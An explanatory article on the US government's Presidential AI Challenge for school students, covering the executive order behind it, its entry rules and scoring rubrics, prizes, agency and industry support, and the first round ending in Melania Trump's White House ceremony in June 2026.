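# The Presidential AI Challenge: Melania Trump and the US government's AI contest for school students

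## What the Presidential AI Challenge is and the order that created it (April to July 2025)

The Presidential AI Challenge is a US government contest in which school students and teachers use artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle a problem in their community or classroom. On June 9, 2026, First Lady Melania Trump honored its first national champions at the White House, including six student teams whose projects ranged from a homework helper to a navigation aid for visually impaired people. More than 20,000 students had taken part, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Honors America's Next Generation of Top AI Talent* (2026). They came from all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and 49 Defense Department schools in ten countries.

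The contest was already in its tenth month that week. The First Lady had announced it on August 26, 2025, the date on the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Nationwide Presidential AI Challenge* (2025), and President Donald Trump had ordered it four months earlier. Deseret News (2026) said the contest had run for more than a year, which is true only if the count starts with the president's order. The second round has a new name, the Presidential SI Challenge.

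### A few terms, and who controls American schools

In the United States, K-12 means schooling from kindergarten to twelfth grade, roughly ages 5 to 18. Federal law defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue objectives set by people, so a spam filter would qualify.

Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. *White House Honors AI Challenge Winners as Tech Backlash Grows* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reports that one of the winning teachers had second graders do this with pictures of insects. Computer vision is machine learning applied to images and video. A high school winner proposed using it to help investigators identify a hotel from a photograph in evidence. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, images or code.

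AI literacy ordinarily means understanding what AI is, how it works and fails, and how to use it responsibly. Trump made promoting it national policy in 2025 without defining it. The U.S. Department of Education defined it a year later, in *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), as technical knowledge, "durable skills," civic awareness and "future ready attitudes." Officials added ethical reasoning, critical social inquiry and creativity after hearing from the public. Bailey (2026), in *The US Department of Education Just Finalized Its AI in Education Priority*, objected that several of these phrases have no settled meaning.

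The federal government does not decide what American schools teach. A federal law dating from 1970 bars agencies from treating their education programs as authority to direct a school's curriculum, teaching, staffing or choice of textbooks. In April 2017, Trump ordered his education secretary to review the department's rules and guidance and to withdraw or revise any that broke such limits.

State and local governments also provide most of the money for public schools, supplying 87 percent of the $947 billion spent in fiscal 2023, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The federal share varies by state. USAFacts' *What percentage of public school funding comes from the federal government?* put it at 6.7 percent in New Jersey and 22.8 percent in Mississippi for 2023–24. A president who wants AI in classrooms can therefore steer grants, recruit companies, hold contests and make speeches,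 but cannot add lessons to the school timetable.

### Executive Order 14277

Trump signed the order on April 23, 2025, and called it a "big deal because AI is where it seems to be at," according to Deseret News. The stated purpose of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), is to keep the United States "a global leader in this technological revolution" by giving young people the skills to use and create AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), issued the same day, states a stronger aim, to "maintain America's global dominance." The U.S. Department of Energy's *About the Challenge* attributes that goal to the order, which does not use the word "dominance."

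The policy has two separate aims, teaching children about AI and using AI to teach them any subject. A school could do either without the other, and the argument for the first, that students will encounter AI at work, does little to support the second. The contest covered both, with student projects about community problems and a separate category for teachers who explain AI or use it in their classrooms.

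To carry out the policy, Trump set up a White House Task Force on AI Education. Its chair is the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), Michael Kratsios. The members are the secretaries of agriculture, labor, energy and education, the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), two senior policy assistants to the president and the special advisor for AI and crypto. The chair may add the heads of other federal agencies and offices, but the task force has no seats for state officials, school districts or teachers.

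Most of the order consists of tasks with dates:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 90 days (July 22, 2025) | Task force plans the Challenge and lists existing federal AI resources; Education Department issues guidance on using grants for AI and finds ways to put its research programs to use |
| 120 days (August 21, 2025) | Education Department, NSF and Agriculture Department take steps to favor AI in teacher training, research and youth programs; Labor Department promotes AI apprenticeships and courses |
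| 12 months after the task force submits its plan | Agencies hold the Challenge |
| 180 days after the first partnerships with industry | Teaching resources from those partnerships are ready for K-12 use |

Trump set few requirements for the contest. It had to have several age categories, separate geographic regions and a variety of themes, and encourage government, universities, philanthropy and industry to work together on "national challenges." He left eligibility, judging and prizes to the task force. A White House fact sheet on the contest has "July24" in its file name, which suggests that the planners finished more or less on time.

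The industry partnerships were to produce standalone online materials on AI literacy and critical thinking. The education secretary was to favor AI in existing teacher-training grants to cut paperwork, improve teacher training and evaluation, help teachers of every subject include the basics of AI in their lessons, and prepare some to teach computer science and AI as separate courses. The agriculture secretary got a similar task for 4-H, the federally supported youth clubs.

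The order's longest section is about work. Trump told the Labor Department to set specific goals for growth in AI-related Registered Apprenticeships, which combine a paid job with training under government-approved standards. He also told the department to give priority in grants to providers that develop AI courses and certificates for high school students, and to encourage states to spend federal job-training money on AI skills for young people.

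An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so it binds only agencies. This one required the task force to plan a contest and the education secretary to issue guidance. Many of its other instructions to agencies are softer, saying that they "shall seek to" form partnerships or "shall take steps to" favor AI, often only as appropriate. The provisions concerning schools are weaker still. For example, two cabinet secretaries are to encourage grant recipients to build partnerships that would encourage states and districts to consider offering courses that earn high school students college credit. A closing clause rules out lawsuits to enforce any part of the order.

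The order provided no new money either. Only Congress can appropriate funds, and Trump made the whole order subject to what Congress had already provided. Route Fifty's *Trump unveils sweeping order to bring AI into US education* (2025) described the order as drawing on existing grant programs. The order repeatedly uses the word "existing" to describe funding vehicles, research programs and discretionary funds. Because the total grant money is fixed, giving preference to AI projects takes money away from other applicants. Even the contest's prizes depend on available funding, under the official rules that ORISE published.

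### Who runs the contest

The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) administers the Challenge for the Department of Energy. The White House's *Presidential AI Challenge* page links to ORISE for more information, and ORISE publishes the official list of winners, *2026 National Champions* (2026). The Energy Department's own site hosts an earlier version of the rules, *Official Rules and Permission Forms*. The federal museum and library agency, IMLS, directed questions about the contest to an address at the department's Office of Science.

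The Energy Department hosts the Challenge, although the order would have allowed any agency on the task force to do so. The Education Department has supported it, and Education Secretary Linda McMahon told a task force meeting that her department was "fully aligned" with the Challenge, according to The Answer San Diego's *White House announces new AI Education initiative*. She said the goal was to "empower states and schools" to explore AI in whatever way suits them, and a federal official can't go much further than that.

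The White House provides the challenge's name, its publicity and the setting for the final, and OSTP leads through Kratsios, who chairs the task force. The NSF's director sits on the task force, and the foundation helped fund some of the competing teams. In June 2026, NSF announced that one of those teams, led by a second-grade teacher in North Carolina, had become a national champion.

### The pledge, the Action Plan and the grant guidance

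The order's first visible result came on June 30, 2025, when the White House (2025) announced that more than 60 organizations had signed a Pledge to America's Youth; K-12 Dive, a trade news site, counted 67 companies and associations. The signers included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to THE Journal's *More than 60 Organizations Sign White House Pledge to Support AI Education* (2025). They pledged to provide funding, teaching materials, technology, teacher training, "and/or" technical expertise and mentoring over four years.

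Because the pledge says "and/or" and sets no minimum, a company could fulfill it with a large grant or with a few webinars. Several signers also sell the AI products that schools would be adopting, so free tools and training can serve the company as well as the student. Some commitments were more definite. Anthropic, which signed in August, promised $1 million over three years to PicoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University cybersecurity program for middle and high school students.

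America's AI Action Plan, the administration's general strategy for AI, came out in July 2025, three months after the order that created the contest. The connection between the contest and the plan looks like a later addition. In the rules on the ORISE site, organizers present early training in AI as necessary for "accelerating AI innovation," one of the plan's three pillars, but the corresponding paragraph in the earlier U.S. Department of Energy version has no such sentence.

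The Education Department's guidance came more directly from the order. On July 22, 2025, Trump's deadline, the department sent a letter to current and future grantees about spending federal money on AI. The letter covers teaching materials, intensive tutoring, and advice on college and careers, repeating the order's list almost word for word. THE Journal's *ED Offers Guidance on the Use of Federal Grants* (2025) reported that schools could, for example, develop or buy AI-based materials. Officials affirmed that existing programs already allowed such spending if it met the usual legal conditions. They also asked schools to protect students' privacy and involve parents in decisions about new tools.

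The administration offered schools more encouragement than help with AI. K-12 Dive noted that it had closed the Education Department's Office of Educational Technology in March 2025 and was working to dismantle the department. More than 400 school district leaders had just written to Congress that the closure left a gap in guidance, including on responsible use of AI. Keith Krueger, who heads the association behind the letter, asked who would help districts with AI or cybersecurity if the department disappeared.

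Alongside the letter, McMahon proposed a "supplemental priority" for AI, a preference that the department can attach to competitions for its discretionary grants. The department can consider only applications that meet the priority, give them an advantage, or invite them without favoring them. Bailey stressed that this is neither a mandate nor a new program, and a school that never applies for such a grant can ignore it.

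More than 300 parties commented before the priority took effect on May 13, 2026. Opponents wanted children to develop basic skills before using AI, or wanted AI out of classrooms entirely. Others asked for parental consent, cybersecurity standards and disclosure of how vendors use student data. The U.S. Department of Education added language on ethical and age-appropriate use but declined to impose those requirements. It said states and localities are best placed to decide about safety, and did not argue that it lacked the power to act. Deference to local control only partly explains the choice, because attaching a privacy condition to a voluntary grant is much milder than dictating a curriculum. Bailey found the document otherwise thoughtful but suggested that the department might regret leaving out parental consent.

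### How the First Lady came to front it

The order gives Melania Trump no role. Her connection to the contest comes from her earlier work on children's issues, which has been the center of her public activity since 2017 and has included campaigns against bullying (Giella, 2026, *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students*). In the spring of 2025 that work extended to AI when she campaigned for the Take It Down Act, which the president signed in May. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

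The same month, she released an audiobook of her memoir read by an AI copy of her voice. She drew on that experience in the contest's launch video, where, according to the White House, she spoke of both the promise and the risks of AI. She also predicted that AI would soon be "the engine driving every business sector" and said it was important for America to lead the world.

Melania Trump became the contest's public face when she announced it on August 26. Kelly had already reported the official launch at the start of the month in *Presidential AI Challenge Seeks Innovative AI Solutions for Learning and Community*, and the first version of the rules set registration to open on August 25.

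## The rules: who could enter, how entries were judged and what they could win (August 2025)

Melania Trump launched the Challenge with a short video comparing AI with early aviation. She said America "once led the world into the skies" and was "poised to lead again" (Superville, 2025, *Melania Trump wants you to use AI to solve your community issues*). She named the Wright brothers in a statement to the New York Post, according to IBTimes UK's *Melania Trump's 'Presidential AI Challenge' Announcement Brutally Mocked Online*. Axios' *Melania Trump unveils new "age of AI" challenge for students and teachers* (2025) reports that she also told the Post she hoped to become the "First Lady of Technology."

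Kratsios made a more practical case on *Fox & Friends* the same day. He told people who fear that AI weakens students' thinking that AI tools "are not just crutches so you don't have to do your homework." Students could also use them to improve their communities. KSL's *Melania Trump issues 'AI challenge' to America's K-12 kids* gave the examples of planning better school bus routes and identifying native plants in local gardens. A good project of this kind would show that AI can help a motivated team with adult support. It would reveal little about how the same students use chatbots for homework, so the contest could not settle whether AI weakens their thinking.

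### Who could enter

Students chose between two tracks. In Track I, teams wrote a detailed proposal for using AI to address a problem they had observed in their community, but did not have to build anything. In Track II, they built a working solution, such as a phone app, a website or a process. Teachers could enter Track III(a) by teaching an AI concept in a new way, or Track III(b) by using AI tools to improve their teaching or run their classrooms. Projects could use any type of AI, including chatbots, robotics and decision trees.

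The age categories and team sizes come from the White House's *Guidebook for Participation* (2025), dated August 26:

| Category | Team | Tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary (grades K-5) | A group or class of any size, led by a teacher or community leader | I or II |
| Middle school (grades 6-8) | One to four students and a supervising adult | I or II |
| High school (grades 9-12) | One to four students and a supervising adult | I or II |
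| Educator | One to three teachers | III |

The supervising adult had to be at least 18 and could be a parent, a teacher or another member of the community. The adult registered the team, collected the forms, submitted the project and accompanied students to the online office hours, where students could question AI experts.

Entrants in Track III had to be full-time classroom teachers at a public, charter or private school. Parents who taught their children at home qualified if they had proof, such as a letter of intent to homeschool or a dated receipt for the year's curriculum. An earlier draft of the rules, on the U.S. Department of Energy site, would have admitted any K-12 instructor. The final version excluded part-time teachers and after-school instructors, although they could still lead a student team.

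The draft limited elementary students to "passive learning," meaning they would get no training in creating or actively using AI tools. Organizers had dropped this limit by the launch. Children could use age-appropriate tools under an adult's direct supervision and within the tools' terms of service, many of which set a minimum age.

Entry was voluntary, but every student needed a form signed by a parent or guardian. Parents had to agree to let their children work with volunteer mentors from government, companies and universities, and parents of elementary students also had to agree to the use of AI tools. The form also served as a media release. Under the terms that ORISE published, participants kept the rights to their work, allowed the government to publish it, and gave up any legal claims against the government and its partners over the contest. Although the contest required parental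 consent, the Education Department later declined to require it of schools that receive AI grants.

Anyone who met the age and school conditions could enter a project, and teams could choose whether to compete for championships and cash. Every team with a complete, compliant project earned a Presidential Certificate of Participation and a chance in prize drawings. Only US citizens, US nationals (people from American Samoa) and lawful permanent residents could compete. In middle and high school, this condition applied to every student and the supervising adult, so one teammate on a temporary visa made the whole team ineligible to compete. In the elementary category, it applied only to the adult leader.

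The White House's *Presidential AI Challenge Fact Sheet* obscured the distinction by stating that "all participants" must be citizens, nationals or permanent residents. A family that read only the fact sheet could have wrongly concluded that their child could not take part.

### What teams submitted

Each entry was a single PDF of no more than ten pages, due on January 20, 2026. It had to include a narrative of at least 500 words explaining the project and citing its tools and sources. Track I teams added a link to a poster. Track II teams and teachers linked to a video of up to four minutes or another demonstration. Someone outside the team could film and edit the video as long as the team created its content. Teams also certified that the work was original and made for the Challenge, and that they had credited all AI tools, research and borrowed material.

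ORISE's *Requirements and Deliverables* suggested questions for teams to consider in the narrative, but teams did not have to answer all of them. One question for Track I was whether the proposal was "realistic, effective, and responsible." Track II teams could explain how the AI component worked, how they checked its output and how accurate they found it.

The Energy Department draft had also banned teams from using "ChatGPT or other AI tools" to create the narrative, but this ban is not in the August guidebook. The narrative still had to be "team-authored," though teams were to cite any tools they had used to prepare it, which implies that they could use some. Students and judges had to decide for themselves how much a chatbot could write before the text was no longer the team's own. Loosening this rule was odd in a contest meant to show that AI is more than a crutch, but organizers would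 have struggled to enforce a ban.

The White House also named topics of special interest. ORISE lists six in the official rules:

- better jobs
- safer schools and communities
- meal plans that are healthier or cost less
- better, cheaper housing and transportation
- help for teachers in tailoring learning plans to their students
- a "skills report card" to go with a student's transcript

ORISE's *Register and Complete the Challenge* has a revised list of topics. It omits jobs, housing and transportation and adds a single topic covering healthy peer engagement and "a safer digital future." Kelly printed the revised list on August 1, so the change came before the launch. The new topic may have been added because it is close to the First Lady's own work on bullying and online abuse. Teams could choose problems that weren't on the list.

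### The scoring rubrics

At least three judges scored each eligible project out of 100, using a rubric that set a maximum number of points for each criterion. Organizers changed the rubrics for Tracks I and II while teams were still working. In a second edition of the White House's *Guidebook for Participation* (2025), dated September 30, both are marked as updated on December 8, six weeks before the deadline.

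**Track I, proposals**

| Criterion | August | December |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition and community relevance | 15 | 10 |
| Relevance to the President and his Administration (first tie-break) | 10 | 10 |
| AI application plan (second tie-break) | 20 | 20 |
| Research and accuracy | 20 | 15 |
| Process and development | 15 | 15 |
| Originality and creativity | 10 | 10 |
| Use and validation of AI concepts | 10 | 10 |
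| Poster quality | none | 10 |

**Track II, working solutions**

| Criterion | August | December |
|---|---|---|
| Problem identification and impact | 10 | 10 |
| Relevance to the President and his Administration (first tie-break) | 10 | 10 |
| Technical implementation (second tie-break) | 20 | 20 |
| Process and development | 15 | 20 |
| Use of AI and validation | 15 | 20 |
| Originality and creativity | 10 | 10 |
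| Supporting narrative | 10 | none |
| Presentation and media quality | 10 | 10 |

The December changes affected scoring in the two tracks differently. In Track II, organizers moved ten points from the written narrative to development and validation, which rewarded teams for building and checking something. In Track I, they moved ten points from the community problem and the research behind the proposal to the poster.

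**Track III, teachers**

| Criterion | III(a), teaching AI | III(b), using AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional innovation | 15 | 15 |
| Relevance to the President and his Administration (first tie-break) | 10 | 10 |
| Engagement and relevance (second tie-break) | 15, for students | 15, for other educators |
| Clarity and accuracy of AI content | 15 | 15 |
| Process and planning | 15 | 15 |
| Use and validation of AI tools | 15 | 15 |
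| Presentation | 15 | 15 |

In every track, including for elementary school entries, judges could award up to ten points for a project's relevance to the "priorities, values, or vision" of the president and his administration. The guidebook doesn't define the phrase further, so much depended on how each judge read it. It could mean a preference for the topics on the White House's list or a test of political agreement. A school safety project would probably do well on either reading, but a plan to cut a town's carbon emissions might not.

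The criterion was a late addition. It is missing from the Department of Energy's *Requirements and Deliverables*, apparently an earlier draft. In the fuller draft on the same site, it applied to students but not to teachers, and the August guidebook extended it to everyone. To make room for its ten points, organizers reduced the points for problem definition and the AI application plan in Track I, and for technical implementation and process in Track II. For teachers, they took five points from innovation and five from the clarity and accuracy of AI content.

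### An invented entry, scored

Suppose that three high school students in a river town enter Track II with an app that detects blocked storm drains. Residents photograph a drain, and a computer vision model labels it clear or blocked, so that the town's road crew knows where to go before heavy rain. The students trained the model on 600 photographs and tested it on another 100. One judge, using the December rubric, might score the project like this:

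| Criterion | What the judge finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and impact | The team names the streets that flooded last year and the households affected | 9 of 10 |
| Relevance to the President | The app could make the community safer, a listed topic, but the team never makes the connection | 6 of 10 |
| Technical implementation | The app works in the video, and the team explains its ready-made image tool fairly well | 16 of 20 |
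| Process and development | The first version failed on wet pavement, and the team collected more photographs to fix it | 17 of 20 |
| Use of AI and validation | The model labeled 88 of the 100 test photographs correctly, but the team does not report how many blocked drains it missed | 16 of 20 |
| Originality | Other towns have similar reporting apps | 6 of 10 |
| Presentation | The video is clear but rushed at the end | 8 of 10 |
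| **Total** | | **78 of 100** |

The rubric has only a maximum score for each criterion and no description of what separates a 6 from an 8, so two judges could easily give the same entry different totals. The guidebook also has no formula for combining the judges' scores.

If a rival entry in the same class also has 78 points, including 8 for relevance to the president, it wins the tie, even though it has 70 points out of 90 on the other criteria and the storm drain app has 72. Whenever the first tie-break decides a contest, the winner has fewer points on the other criteria, because the totals are equal and the winner has more points for presidential relevance.

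The students could have closed that gap with a single sentence linking the app to the White House's interest in safer communities, which might have earned two or three points, about as many as a proper count of missed drains.

### What the points rewarded

Grouping the criteria by what they measure makes it easier to compare the tracks. The figures below use the December points for Tracks I and II:

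| What the criteria measure | Track I | Track II | Track III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, use and checking of AI | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Originality | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Presentation | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Relevance to the President | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The problem, research, process and engagement | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The rubrics gave understanding and use of AI more weight than originality and presentation combined in Tracks I and II, and equal weight in Track III. But they did not score understanding separately from results. The 20 points for technical implementation in Track II covered both "technical understanding and functionality," so a team with a smooth app made from ready-made parts could earn many of them without being able to explain how its model learned. This is relevant to the later objection that students may not have learned the foundations.

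Accuracy testing mattered most in Track II, where 20 points for use and validation covered both how the team had built AI into its solution and how it had checked the result. Teams could check it through "testing, accuracy evaluation, or user feedback if applicable." A team could therefore rely on user feedback without measuring accuracy, though a strict judge might mark it down. Testing was also among the things to describe under process and development, but no points in any track depended on an accuracy figure alone. In Track I there was usually nothing to test, and judges assessed whether the proposed methods were sound and realistic.

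Responsible use had no criterion of its own. According to ORISE's scoring page, judges should consider whether a Track I team has explained how AI could be applied "responsibly," and originality in Track II includes a "responsible application of AI." Neither phrase is in the guidebook's rubrics for students. The guidebook's rubrics use "responsibly" only in Track III(b), as part of a 15-point criterion about engaging other educators. A judge could use another criterion to reward a student team that discussed privacy or bias in its narrative, but a team that ignored both would not automatically lose points.

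### From state to national champion

The competition had state, regional and national levels. At the state level, judges scored the submitted documents and organizers sorted the results by state, category and track. State champions then presented their projects live online to a regional panel and answered questions, which was the judges' first chance to see how well students understood their own work. Regional and national judges used presentation scores along with the original scoring guides.

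Under the rules, there were 59 places for state-level champions in each class, a class being a combination of age category and track. Each of the 50 states had one place, and the seven states with at least 15 members in the House of Representatives (California, Florida, Illinois, New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas) each had a second. The District of Columbia had one, and the territories shared one. A diagram in the White House's fact sheet also shows 59 state champions, narrowing to five regional champions and one national champion.

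Small states had an advantage at this stage. California had two places in each class and Wyoming had one, although California has more than 60 times as many people. Places were spread more evenly across the five regions, each of which had 11 or 12 state places per class.

The August guidebook divided entries into seven classes, with two tracks in each of the three student categories and one class for teachers. The contest could therefore have produced at most 413 state champions (7 × 59), 35 regional champions (7 × 5) and seven national champions. There would be fewer if a small state or the territories had no eligible entry in some class.

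These totals were out of date within weeks. The September edition of the White House guidebook lists Track III(a) and Track III(b) separately at all three levels, and ORISE later named a national champion in each. With eight classes, there could be up to 472 state champions, 40 regional champions and eight national champions.

Defense Department schools complicate the count further. Their teachers were eligible, but the published rules have no separate places for the schools. In April 2026, the agency that runs them announced state champions at nine schools (DoWEA 2026). One is in Georgia, and Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that its team was a Georgia state winner. The other eight are overseas, in Japan, South Korea, Belgium, Spain, Italy and Germany. That number would fit if organizers treated the overseas schools together as another state, with one champion in each of eight classes.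 In that case, the maximum was 60 × 8 = 480 state champions.

The White House chose which regional champions to invite to the three-day June final in Washington, after a government review of the students, their projects and the adults accompanying them. The Energy Department draft had estimated that about 100 students and educators might attend. Under the terms and conditions, the government chose winners at its discretion, and being chosen gave nobody a legal right to a prize.

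### The prizes

State and regional champions received a certificate, online resources and cloud credits (prepaid use of a company's computing services). According to the guidebook, the resources and credits came from organizations that invest in AI education. Only national champions could win cash.

The prize in the middle school, high school and educator categories was $10,000 for each team member. In the elementary category, a single $10,000 prize went to the school, homeschool or community group, so the children received no money. Organizers may have set a single prize because elementary teams had no size limit. At $10,000 per child, a winning class of 25 would have cost $250,000.

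Each older student on a winning team would receive $10,000, regardless of the team's size, so a team of four would receive $40,000. If the supervising adult does not count as a team member, the largest possible cash total across the eight classes was $240,000, made up of $160,000 for four full student teams, $60,000 for two full teams of teachers and $20,000 for two elementary groups. The teams that won in 2026 were smaller. ORISE lists six older students, four teachers and two elementary groups, which comes to $120,000 under the same rule.

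## The first round, from registration to the White House ceremony (September 2025 to June 2026)

Teams had 21 weeks to prepare an entry, from when registration opened in August to the January deadline. The competition then ran for almost five more months.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Registration opens |
| September 15 | Webinars, mentoring and office hours begin |
| January 20, 2026 | Projects due |
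| March 16 | Planned announcement of state champions (April 1 at the latest) |
| March 27 to April 13 | Regional finals, held online |
| April 16 | Planned announcement of regional champions (May 1 at the latest) |
| June 7 to 10 | National finals and related events in Washington |

### Help from government and companies

The First Lady hosted a meeting of the AI education task force on September 4, 2025, with cabinet secretaries and technology executives. "The robots are here. Our future is no longer science fiction," she told them, according to Axios' *Melania on AI in education* (2025). By then, more than 135 organizations had pledged to support AI education, according to the American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents. Just over 60 had done so by June.

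Official help for teams began 11 days later. Teams had to register before they could join live training or talk to a mentor. The Energy Department's Presidential AI Challenge page listed weekly office hours on Zoom, held on Mondays from 7 to 8 p.m. Eastern time. They started at 4 p.m. in California, but at 1 a.m. in Germany and on Tuesday morning in Japan, where the Defense Department has some of its schools. Teams there would have had to rely on recorded webinars and email.

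Under the early rules from the U.S. Department of Energy, office hours were to run until December 15 and again from January 5 to 19, the evening before the deadline. If organizers held them every Monday in those periods, there were 17 hours in total for the whole country. Most teams must have got most of their help elsewhere, from the supervising adult, a school or one of the outside organizations.

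Amazon, one of those organizations, ran its own webinars and office hours and promoted PartyRock, a website for making AI apps without writing code. Its cloud computing business, AWS, offered a guide called *Build your Presidential AI Challenge project with PartyRock*. A user describes an app in plain words, and an assistant called Whiskers generates a complete first version. The user can then connect parts of the app so that the text from one becomes the input for the next. The guide's schedule set aside two weeks for finding a problem and planning, at least a week for building, and a last week for the video and paperwork, so a team could start in December and still finish.

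PartyRock was an odd fit for a children's contest because its users must be at least 18. AWS suggested that teachers operate it in guided lessons while students worked on the problem and worded the prompts. Students could learn something useful about giving a model clear instructions and testing its answers, but much less about how models are trained. A judge watching a video of the finished app could not easily tell how much of it the team had worked out.

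NSF's *Supplemental Funding Requests to Support K-12 Artificial Intelligence Teams* invited researchers who already held its education grants to ask for up to $25,000 more to act as "Team Catalysts," who would recruit, coordinate and mentor teams. The money could pay for equipment, software, travel, or stipends for students and teachers. NSF expected to support about 100 teams. Requests were due November 7, which left less than 11 weeks to review them, pay the researchers and finish the projects.

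NSF made 40 awards worth close to $1 million in total, so most recipients must have received nearly the maximum. The total is about eight times the $120,000 in prize money that the rules imply for the eight winning teams. An award could cover more than one team. The University of North Dakota, for example, sponsored at least three teams, including one in Montana and one in Wyoming. NSF named only the teams that advanced, so it is unclear whether the number of teams it supported reached 100.

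According to NSF's list, 17 of the supported teams reached the state level. Their projects included a parking system, a tool for elder care and a lesson on bias in AI. Only one went further, the insect project by the North Carolina teacher Carrie Robledo, which became a national champion. There were 11 or 12 state places for each regional one, so if all 17 teams were state champions, chance alone would have given them one or two regional titles. The results therefore offer no sign that the funding helped teams beyond the state level. NSF did not report how many funded teams won nothing, which we would need to know to judge whether the funding helped teams reach the state level.

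Schools could not apply for this money. A teacher needed a connection to a researcher with the right kind of grant, and many teachers have none. NSF tried to offset this by asking every applicant for a plan to reach places "particularly in need of AI education resources." Some looked far away for teams, including Tufts University in Massachusetts, which supported two from Missouri.

### The First Lady's "Age of Imagination"

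On January 16, 2026, four days before projects were due, Melania Trump opened an online lesson for K-12 students called Zoom Ahead: AI for Tomorrow's Leaders. Zoom (2026), the video-call company, organized it and announced that she would speak live from the White House.

Melania Trump told students that they were living in the "Age of Imagination," when AI can satisfy their curiosity "almost magically, in seconds." They could use it to make films, fashion, songs or a hit game, according to her prepared remarks in the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Inspires America's Children to be Curious* (2026). She also warned them never to use AI "as a quick solution" or surrender their thinking to it.

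The two messages are in tension, since an answer that arrives in seconds is a quick solution. She reconciled them by saying that the most powerful skill is now knowing what to ask and how to "think beyond the first answer." That is sensible advice, but a child needs some knowledge of a subject to see what is wrong with a first answer, and she described memorization as something that opened doors "in the past."

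She did not mention the Challenge in her prepared remarks, which is surprising because she was speaking to the right audience and the deadline was the following Tuesday. It may have been too late to recruit anyone, since a new team would have had only a holiday weekend to collect consent forms and build something.

The White House first said that the workshop had reached "thousands of schools," and later gave the number as "approximately 2,600 schools" in *First Lady Melania Trump's State of the Union Guests Reflect Her Impact*. It did not say how many students watched, or whether the count included schools that registered but never logged in.

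The First Lady's guests at the State of the Union address included Everest Nevraumont, an 11-year-old from Austin, Texas, who speaks publicly in favor of AI in education. Everest attends the Alpha School, which uses AI to personalize lessons. By inviting Everest, the First Lady promoted AI as a way to teach every subject, while student teams in the Challenge were using it on problems in their communities.

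### State champions, regional finals and a humanoid robot

Under the published calendar, state champions could have as few as 11 days between learning they had won and presenting to a regional panel. Each of the five regions held its final online on a single day. DoWEA, which runs the military's schools, did not announce its state champions publicly until April 13, the last day on the calendar for regional finals. ORISE's *2026 Regional Winners* lists the regional champions by region.

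The First Lady's best-known AI event of the year was separate from the contest and took place two days before the regional finals began. On March 25 she closed a White House summit of Fostering the Future Together, a group of leaders' spouses she had brought together to discuss children, education and technology. Guests included Brigitte Macron of France and Martha Nawrocka of Poland. Melania Trump walked up the red carpet to the East Room beside a humanoid robot, Figure 03, according to the Associated Press' *Melania Trump Shares the Spotlight With a Robot* (2026).

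The robot walked around the panelists' table to the center of the room and thanked the First Lady in a synthetic voice for the invitation. It then gave greetings in ten more languages and walked back out. Its maker, the California startup Figure AI, had introduced the model five months earlier for household work such as laundry and washing dishes. Figure AI's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that it was the first humanoid robot in the White House.

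At the same summit, the First Lady described a future in which a robot named Plato would teach children classical studies. It would always be available and patient, Langreo and Prothero reported. The robot that walked through the room and delivered a greeting did not show that Plato was close. Those are real achievements in robotics, but a teacher also has to notice that a child is lost, work out why and try another explanation.

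Still, the robot probably shaped many people's understanding of the First Lady's interest in AI. A parent who saw the pictures from the summit could reasonably have concluded that Melania Trump wanted machines to replace teachers. The contest was much more modest, and its rules required an adult on every team.

### The finals and the ceremony of June 9

Finalists showed their projects in Washington on Monday, June 8, according to ORISE. The rules allowed at most 40 teams at this stage. Organizers announced the winners the same day, so the teams already knew the results when they went to the White House on Tuesday.

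The ceremony took place in the East Room. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins attended but did not speak, according to the Washington Examiner's *First lady celebrates AI challenge finalists* (2026). The First Lady thanked both for their support. She spoke first, followed by Kratsios, who helped present the awards. IANS's *Indian-American students among White House AI challenge winners* (2026) reported that the winners included two teams of educators as well as the six student teams, and that a reception followed in the Rose Garden.

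Melania Trump's speech was short and almost entirely celebratory. "Today is about opening doors," she said, and she told the students to keep using AI "as a muse." She predicted that AI would profoundly change society, make education more personal, and make publicly funded social programs more efficient. She had spoken of risks in the launch video and in January had warned against relying on AI, but the full text the White House published contains no such caution.

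She also asked the students "to safeguard America's leading position in the world of technology." That was her only reference to international competition. She did not mention China or name any other foreign country.

Kratsios talked more about the contest itself. "AI is a magical technology, but it can and needs to be demystified," he said, according to IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026). He said the contest's "simple" purpose was to bring young Americans together in using AI to improve life in their communities. He also said it had helped "every kind of young American" design projects, including those who do not focus on science and mathematics. The government has published nothing about what participants study, so outsiders cannot check how many such students there were.

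He then listed some of their projects, including tools for local government, crime fighting and protection against hazardous chemicals, and added that "they all succeeded." That was generous, because Track I teams only had to write a proposal, and a proposed tool can't succeed until someone builds it.

The passages from Kratsios's speech that IANS, UPI and Deseret News quoted do not mention China. No full transcript seems to be public, so he could have mentioned it in a part that no reporter quoted. The First Lady's words are known, and they do not fit the description of the contest as an effort to catch up with China, because she spoke of safeguarding a lead, which implies that she believes the country already has one.

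### How many students took part

The First Lady said that more than 20,000 students had participated, and Kratsios said that competitors had produced more than 2,500 projects, a figure that UPI's *Melania Trump hosts AI Challenge Awards for educators, students* also reported. That is about eight students per project, which seems too high at first because middle and high school teams were limited to four students. Even with four students each, 2,500 projects would account for only 10,000 students.

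The gap looks larger if the winning teams are used as a guide. The six winning student teams had 15 members in total, an average of 2.5, and three of the four older teams consisted of one student working alone. If all 2,500 projects had come from teams of that average size, about 6,250 students would have made them. But the winners may not be typical, because a determined teenager working alone may do better than a class project.

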